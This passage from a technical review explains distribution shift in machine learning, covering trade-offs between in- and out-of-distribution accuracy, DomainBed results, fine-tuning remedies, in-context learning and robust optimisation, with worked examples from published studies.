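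These results show that trade-offs occur on real data, but not that they are common or large. One of the four datasets was Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately included misleading backgrounds. On another, yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, and a small trade-off appeared only among the best networks. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of trade-offs is hard to estimate. Their findings are compatible with those of Wenzel and colleagues, because a network that is better overall can do better on both kinds of data even if training it longer raises one accuracy and lowers the other.

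The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also avoidable. Teney and colleagues report that the best methods for that dataset use additional knowledge of the task and are more accurate, both in and out of distribution, than any model in their experiments. The trade-off therefore comes from how these classifiers learn from the data, not from the task itself.

Teney and colleagues doubt that scale alone would prevent such conflicts, because more data from the same source would have the same biases. If 95% of a thousand bird pictures have a matching background, so will about 95% of a million. But the number of mismatched pictures would rise from 50 to about 50,000, which may be enough for a network to learn to recognise the bird on any background. More data of the same kind should therefore help most with combinations that are rare in the training data and least with those that are absent.

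### Test data that cannot reveal a spurious feature

Larger models can also appear robust because relying on a spurious feature never lowers their accuracy on the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. The benchmarks are meant to test whether changes in spurious correlations harm a model, but their shifts don't change those correlations in a way that does.

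Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. Suppose several networks differ only in how often they follow colour when colour and shape disagree. Where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, as in one training domain, following colour more often raises accuracy. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test data, following it more often also raises test accuracy, so a plot of one accuracy against the other slopes upwards. The slope turns downwards only when agreement in the test data falls below 75%. An upward slope would therefore appear even if the most accurate network relied entirely on colour.

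Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen as saying that researchers in this field tend to assume ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. A large model's high score on a benchmark with mild shifts doesn't justify that assumption. But this may not matter to users who will only encounter mild shifts, because the spurious feature will keep helping them.

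A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts and hide them in an average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which better networks do worse. For each dataset they trained hundreds or thousands of networks and recorded which test examples each one got right. An algorithm then looked for a subset of a given size that minimised

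correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the subset)

across the networks. They used some of the networks to find the subset and others to test it. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
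| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (objects from four photograph collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in several styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the examples that networks most often got wrong, so the algorithm wasn't just collecting difficult images. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when the networks used to find the subset and those used to test it came from different families.

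A share as large as 77% can come with only a small loss in accuracy. Suppose a better network corrects 900 errors on 10,000 pictures and makes 100 new ones. Removing the 900 corrected pictures leaves 91% of the data, and on this subset the better network does worse by only about 1 point. Most pictures in such a subset can be ones that both networks get right or both get wrong. A small loss can also produce a strong negative correlation if it is consistent, because correlation does not measure the size of a change.

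The search is still useful if the misclassified images have something in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images were labelled with a pleural disease (a disease of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% in the full test set. Networks that did better overall did worse on patients with these conditions. Most of the other datasets had no records that could explain the failures, and using language models to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results.

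Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but softened this to "can be" in the published version.

The results for vision-language models, which match images with text, bear more directly on scale. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without fine-tuning them on these tasks. On the subsets where better fine-tuned networks had done worse, better vision-language models generally did better, with correlations of at least 0.62. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. The "familiar" pictures were as new to these models as the selected ones, unless both were already in their training data. But a model that has never trained on one group of hospitals also can't have learned the shortcuts that work only there, so part of the conflict may come from fine-tuning.

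### How fine-tuning loses robustness

A pretrained network can be fine-tuned in two standard ways. Full fine-tuning changes all its weights, while linear probing changes only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. According to Teney and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues found that early in fine-tuning, pretrained networks are unusually robust for their accuracy, but they lose this advantage by the end.

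Teney and colleagues saw a similar difference on CivilComments, where a model has to recognise toxic comments about different groups of people. With linear probing, the version with the best average accuracy also had close to the best accuracy on the worst-performing group. With full fine-tuning, the two accuracies usually peaked at different stages of training, so stopping at the best average reduced accuracy on that group.

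Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A tiny network is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the correct answer is a + b, and the network computes

v × (p·a + q·b)

Pretraining has already produced good features (p = q = 1), but the last layer is new and starts at v = 0. In the fine-tuning data, b is always zero.

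Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, so the network gives the correct answer for any a and b. Full fine-tuning changes both v and p until v × p = 1, which with small training steps happens at about v = 0.79 and p = 1.27. The weight q doesn't change, because b is always zero in the fine-tuning data. The network now computes a + 0.79b, which fits the fine-tuning data exactly but underestimates b's contribution by 21% when b isn't zero.

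The remedy is to do linear probing first and then full fine-tuning. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the training error is zero and nothing changes. Across ten datasets with shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than linear probing in distribution and 7 points less accurate out of distribution. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning alone by 1 point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution.

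Wenzel and colleagues found less benefit in freezing the pretrained features. Full fine-tuning did better on most of their tasks when all the training data were available. With only ten examples per class, training just the last layer was better on 40% of the tasks. The two results may differ because Kumar and colleagues expect fine-tuning to damage features when the features are good to begin with and the shift is large. Features learned from ImageNet may be a poor starting point for tissue slides, and training only the last layer can't improve them.

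Wortsman and colleagues (2021) offer another remedy in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tune a model such as CLIP, which can already classify images without further training, and then average each weight with its original value:

final weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. On five shifts related to ImageNet, accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.6 points.

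These gains show that much of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning is avoidable, but some of the conflict remains. Averaging needs an original model that can already do the task, and the user has to choose α. A value close to 1 keeps more of what the network learned from the fine-tuning data, including any shortcuts, which help if they still work in deployment and hurt if they don't. Linear probing can also learn shortcuts if the pretrained features include a spurious one that predicts the label in the fine-tuning data.

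### Usual and unusual tasks in one language model

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning or any other change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user might give a model ten pairs of numbers that follow some rule and ask it to complete an eleventh. Robustness then depends on which tasks the pretraining data included.

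Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how common unusual tasks should be in pretraining. They describe each task by a list of numbers θ and call the pretraining distribution of tasks π. A distribution is heavy-tailed if values far from the centre, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution.

They assume that the model makes the best possible use of what pretraining taught it about the frequency of tasks. After T examples in the prompt, its error in identifying the true task θ* is then at most a quantity whose main term that depends on π is proportional to

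log(1/π(θ*)) / T

The model therefore needs more examples for tasks that were rarer in pretraining. The table gives log(1/π(θ*)) for tasks described by a single number, under a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails.

| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
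| 1 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 6.97 |

Pretraining on the heavy-tailed distribution almost halves the value for a task five standard deviations out, but raises it for tasks one or two standard deviations out. If the tasks in use follow the normal distribution, the average is 1.42 after pretraining on the normal distribution and 1.52 after pretraining on the heavy-tailed one. In this example, the increase on usual tasks is small compared with the reduction on very unusual ones.

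Azizian and Hasan tested the prediction by training transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on linear regression problems given as lists of numbers. They varied how heavy the tails of the pretraining distribution were while keeping its variance the same. Normal pretraining gave the lowest error on test tasks close to the centre of the pretraining distribution, while heavy-tailed pretraining gave the lowest error on tasks far from it. Heavier tails also helped with distant tasks when the networks had to predict the next step of a random process that keeps returning to its average.

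This is a strict trade-off, since only the pretraining distribution changed. More data did not remove it, even in the regression experiment, where the supply of pretraining tasks was unlimited and each training step used a new one. A longer prompt does shrink the difference, because the error bound falls in proportion to 1/T.

Heavy tails have another drawback, which more pretraining does reduce. A small set of pretraining tasks contains hardly any unusual ones, and those few can distort what the model learns. Azizian and Hasan prove an upper bound on the resulting error that grows as the tails get heavier and falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pretraining tasks. In the experiments, the advantage of heavy tails on distant tasks disappeared when N was small.

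The bound also grows when each value in a sequence depends strongly on earlier ones, as words in a text do. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a random process with strong dependence, even without a shift, but hardly changed the error when the dependence was weaker.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the experiments used numerical problems, and nobody can list the tasks in a collection of web text or measure their distance from a centre. Azizian and Hasan suggest that a text mixture with many rare tasks may improve in-context learning but make it harder to generalise from limited data. They cite earlier experiments in which heavier tails helped up to a point and then did harm.

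### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train language models further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared how well models trained with each method perform when the rules of a task change.

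In one of their tasks, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the rule each time. The table gives accuracy under the new rules for a model with 11 billion parameters, after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning and after further training of each kind.

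| Task | Before further training | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate under the new rule, while reinforcement learning improved it. Reinforcement learning helped much less in the card game, where the model still failed on most hands. Reinforcement learning also depended on the initial supervised stage, which taught the model to answer in a usable format.

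Supervised fine-tuning may also have failed because of its training data. The rule in the prompt never changed during training, so the model could ignore it and still produce every example answer. Wiles and colleagues required at least two colours in their training data for the same reason.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After supervised fine-tuning with varied instructions, the model handled new instructions well and lost no accuracy on the old ones. For harder problems, such as five-card hands or larger puzzles, it instead needed training on worked solutions as well as final answers. Combining varied instructions with worked solutions helped under both kinds of shift, and matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

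## Whether the shift can be known in advance

Supervised fine-tuning on the card game failed when the rules changed, but worked when the training instructions varied, so a developer who expected new rules could have prevented the failure. Most remedies for distribution shift likewise depend on the user knowing roughly what will change. A user who doesn't know has to find out, guess, or choose a model that does acceptably well under several possible shifts.

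### Choosing settings without test data

Every training method has settings, such as the weight of an invariance penalty. Researchers normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out data from the distribution the model will face, but under a distribution shift they have no such data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is therefore a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

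They built DomainBed, a collection of datasets and programs for comparing methods under the same conditions, and tried three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those parts combined. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that the test domain comes from the same population of domains as the training domains.
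- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain.

Suppose the settings determine whether a network trained on Colored MNIST predicts the label from colour or from shape. In the test domain, the relation between colour and label reverses.

| Selection rule | Score of the colour rule | Score of the shape rule | Choice |
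|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test-domain validation | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Only test-domain validation selects a model that relies on shape, because the test labels show that the relationship between colour and label has reversed. A researcher who then reports 75% accuracy on an "unknown" domain has used that domain's labels to choose the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark. They report these "oracle" results separately and allow each method only 20 checks against the test domain, since a researcher with unlimited access could train on the test data.

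### What DomainBed found

For the 2021 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models with 14 methods on seven image datasets. They used each domain of a dataset in turn as the test domain. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods. One of the methods, CORAL, makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across domains.

| Method | Colored MNIST, training-domain validation | Colored MNIST, oracle | All datasets, training-domain validation | All datasets, leave-one-domain-out | All datasets, oracle |
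|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 57.8% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 58.6% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 52.1% | 58.4% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Worst-group training | 52.1% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.0% | 67.7% | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat well-tuned ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, although in their own figures CORAL leads by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the gains over ERM was statistically significant. Using a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any specialised method gained.

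On Colored MNIST, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation depends on oracle selection. With training-domain validation, all the methods in the table score about 52%, roughly what one would expect from networks that rely on colour whenever it predicts the label consistently across the training domains. In two of the three test cases, a given colour predicts opposite labels in different training domains, so these networks should learn shape and score about 75%. In the third case, they should rely on colour and score about 10%. The average across the three cases would be 53%.

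Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the specialised methods behave like ERM under some settings, for instance when the weight of a penalty is zero. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains will favour these whenever the penalty removes a feature that is useful in those domains. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) argues more broadly that methods mostly differ in how they balance fitting the data against keeping the model simple, and that how a researcher selects that balance matters at least as much as the technique that controls it.

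### Too few training domains

The weak results may also come from the benchmarks. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, point out that the DomainBed datasets have only three to six domains each. They prove that for any learning method there is a family of domains on which its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

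c × min((m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E))

where E is the number of training domains, m is the number of possible inputs, h measures how consistent the labels are across domains, and c is a constant. In this worst case, each domain has its own label for every input, and that label matches the underlying one only somewhat more often than not. Unlimited data from one domain reveal only that domain's labels. A domain is therefore like a single toss of a biased coin, and it takes many tosses to tell which way a nearly fair coin leans. When h is small, halving the bound takes four times as many domains.

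A hospital can't use the theorem to work out how many other hospitals it needs data from, because the constant is unspecified and cancer labels are far more consistent across real hospitals than labels are across the theorem's domains.

Wang and colleagues created up to 192 training domains for Colored MNIST. In each, colour agreed with the label at a random rate between 0% and 100%. In the test domain, colour agreed with the label half the time, so the best possible accuracy was 75%.

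| Training domains | ERM | Worst-group training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

More domains helped every method in the table, but the specialised methods did not outperform ERM. Wang and colleagues used default settings, which may have worsened the results for invariant risk minimisation. The design also favours ERM, because with many random domains colour agrees with the label about half the time overall, so a network trained on the pooled data gains little from using it. If colour had agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in all 192 domains, ERM would probably still have relied on it. Each new domain also added about 7,000 pictures, so more data may explain part of the improvement.

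### Shifts recorded in the order of the data

Training data can contain evidence of shifts even if nobody has divided the data into domains. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which people collected the data. In its example, a robot learns a task from demonstrations while the colour of the table changes slightly between batches. The method trains a network so that a shift detector cannot detect this change from the network's internal features, on the theory that the robot will then also cope with very different tables.

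The detector starts with a sum of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the distribution is changing. If the distribution isn't changing, the sum has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20 times its starting value, so that much growth is good evidence of a shift.

The user still has to know something about the shift. The method has one constraint for covariate shift, which makes all the features look stable over time, and another for concept shift, which makes the features look stable among examples with the same label. Majumdar also assumes that the shifts in deployment exaggerate or reverse those in training. If the table's colour never changed during training, the training data gives the method no basis for ignoring it.

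### Separating changes in inputs from changes in labels

A user with some labelled data from the new distribution can work out how much of a loss in accuracy comes from changes in P(x) and how much from changes in P(y|x). *When Shift Happens* cites *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023), which is about describing shifts in tabular data. Tables suit this analysis because their columns already have meanings.

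Suppose that a model predicts income from a single column, which records whether someone is an employee or self-employed.

| | Old region, share of people | Old region, error | New region, share of people | New region, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 80% | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14% | 100% | 24% |

With the old error rates and the new mix of people, the error would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The change in P(x) therefore accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and the change in P(y|x) for the other 4. More data on self-employed people from the old region might reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires labels from the new region or additional columns.

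This split depends on which columns the table contains. If the self-employed people in the new region are mostly farmers and the table doesn't record occupation, a change in who lives there looks like a change in P(y|x). The calculation also requires the old data to include every type of person found in the new region.

According to *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022), analysts usually examine a shift in tabular data by comparing the averages of the old and new distributions. This comparison misses any change in how columns relate to each other, such as a reversed relation between colour and shape. The paper instead proposes explaining a shift by mapping each point of the old distribution to a point of the new one, which can show which groups moved and how.

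### Telling kinds of shift apart without labels

Ye and colleagues' estimator of diversity and correlation shift requires labels from the new distribution, which are often expensive or late. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs needs no labels, but it usually gives each input a single score for how unusual it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that, except in special cases, very different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of any such score. For example, a score that measures only how far a picture's brightness is from average can't distinguish pictures that are too dark from ones that are too bright.

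The right response depends on the kind of shift. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may be able to classify a damaged photograph of a cat after someone cleans it up, but it has no correct label for a butterfly.

The DISC method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. It adds several levels of noise to a picture, uses the network to remove it, and compares the results on measures such as pixel values, structure and texture. A second network uses all these measurements to identify the kind of shift.

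Jaziri and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and tested five kinds of unfamiliar input: adversarially altered pictures, mirrored pictures, pictures with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. DISC identified the kind correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with at most 52.9% for any single existing score. But ten existing scores combined reached 70.8%, so most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from using several measurements. When ImageNet was the familiar data, DISC reached 62.0%, compared with 33.7% for the combined scores.

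The second network had trained on examples of each kind of shift, so someone had to anticipate the shifts. When an algorithm grouped the inputs without such examples, accuracy fell to 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on ImageNet.

The source of a shift is also difficult to identify when an agent acts in the world. If a robot starts missing its target, its camera may have moved or the floor may have become slippery. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source of shift from an agent's experience as an open problem.

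### Predicting accuracy without labels

A user may not need to know the kind of shift if they can predict how accurate each available model will be. One technique predicts accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of validation pictures, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the new pictures, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Other techniques measure how often several models agree, or whether a prediction stays the same after a slight change to the picture.

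*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such techniques using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most ranked models well under artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, but they generally failed under natural shifts. Earlier evaluations had relied heavily on artificial corruptions, so the techniques looked more dependable than they were.

Colored MNIST shows that a prediction of accuracy can be badly wrong. Suppose a network classifies digits only by colour and scores 85% in training. Half the digits in the test domain are still red and half green, so the network's confidence doesn't change and the first technique still predicts about 85%, but the real accuracy is 10%. Comparing the network with others that rely on colour wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all make the same predictions.

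### What a few labels can reveal

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation imply that no technique using only unlabelled data can rule out such a failure. A few labels can expose a large change, though. If the colour network were still 85% accurate, it would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer of 20 random test pictures right. At its real accuracy of 10%, it would get about two right. Detecting small changes takes many more labels. Measuring an accuracy near 85% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,200.

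Test-domain labels are not allowed in a benchmark for unknown domains, but a hospital that can label 20 of its own scans has no reason to avoid using those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Someone who can't get labels can still prepare for a range of shifts. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model parameters θ that

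minimise the largest value of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

P is the training distribution, Q is a possible test distribution, and D measures how far apart they are. The radius ρ is the largest shift the user wants to prepare for. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training.

A common choice for D is the chi-squared divergence, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)². The worst case for a model with error rate e is then an error rate of

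e + √(ρe(1 − e))

up to a maximum of 100%, because the most harmful Q makes the model's errors more common and its correct answers rarer. The table applies this to the colour and shape rules for Colored MNIST.

| Radius ρ | Colour rule, worst-case error | Shape rule, worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.08 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 51% | 68% |
| 4.41 | 90% | 100% |

A radius of 4.41 is just large enough to include the reversal of colour in the test domain, yet the method still selects the colour rule. The same radius also allows a distribution in which every digit has a flipped label, so the shape rule is always wrong. Protecting against every shift of a given size therefore means protecting against shifts that nobody expects. Yu and colleagues say the approach suffers from over-pessimism. Networks are trained on smoother losses than the error rate, so the figures would differ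 in practice, but mislabelled examples could still dominate the worst case.

This version also just reweights the training examples. It can prepare a model for low-data drift, but if the training data contain only red and green digits, increasing the radius will not add blue ones. Measures based on how far inputs move can include new inputs, but the user then has to decide which movements count as small.

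### Groups and quantiles

Worst-group training avoids some of this pessimism by guarding only against mixtures of groups that the user has named. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

The result of worst-group training depends on how the user defines the groups. If they are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, it should produce a classifier that uses colour. If one group contains the digits whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest, the colour rule has error rates of 0% and 100%, while the shape rule has 25% in both, so worst-group training should produce a classifier that uses shape. Users apply what they know about the shift when they choose the groups, just as they do when they choose γ in anchor regression.

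A quantile objective is less strict. It minimises the error that a chosen share α of domains stays within:

minimise the smallest t such that P(error in a random domain ≤ t) ≥ α

Suppose model A has 10% error at nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth, while model B has 15% at all ten. Model A is better on average (13% against 15%) and at α = 0.9 (10% against 15%), but model B is better in the worst case. A user who can accept one bad hospital in ten should choose A.

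This assumes that future domains come from the same population as the training domains. Estimating a high quantile also requires many domains. With three training hospitals, there is a 73% chance that none belongs to the worst tenth of hospitals. It takes 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%, far more than the number of domains in any DomainBed dataset.

### Three criteria, three methods

Someone choosing one method for a future project may not know whether its shift will resemble the one in Colored MNIST or the one between wildlife cameras in Terra Incognita. The method that looks best can then depend on the criterion used to choose it. The table uses DomainBed's results with leave-one-domain-out validation.

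| Method | Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.7% | 41.4% | 39.1% | 36.7% |
| Mixup | 33.4% | 48.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% |
| CORAL | 39.7% | 46.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| DANN | 40.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% |

Of the 14 methods, Mixup has the highest accuracy if the shift is like the one between cameras, CORAL has the highest average accuracy, and DANN has the highest worst-case accuracy. A rough estimate of the probability of a camera-like shift is enough to choose between them. DANN has the highest expected accuracy if that probability is below about 34%, Mixup if it is above about 72%, and CORAL if it is in between.

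These results are only an illustration. The standard errors on Colored MNIST are between 2.3 and 4.7 points for these three methods, so another run could change their order. All the scores on that dataset are also worse than random guessing.

The networks that Yin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern with a single training set. The ordinary network was best on fog, the noise-trained one had the best average over fog and shot noise, and the adversarially trained one had the best worst-case result, though by less than a point.

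AutoAugment beat all three on both the average and the worst case, so a broadly useful method can remove the need to choose between these criteria. But a user who knew to expect shot noise would still have done better with noise training.
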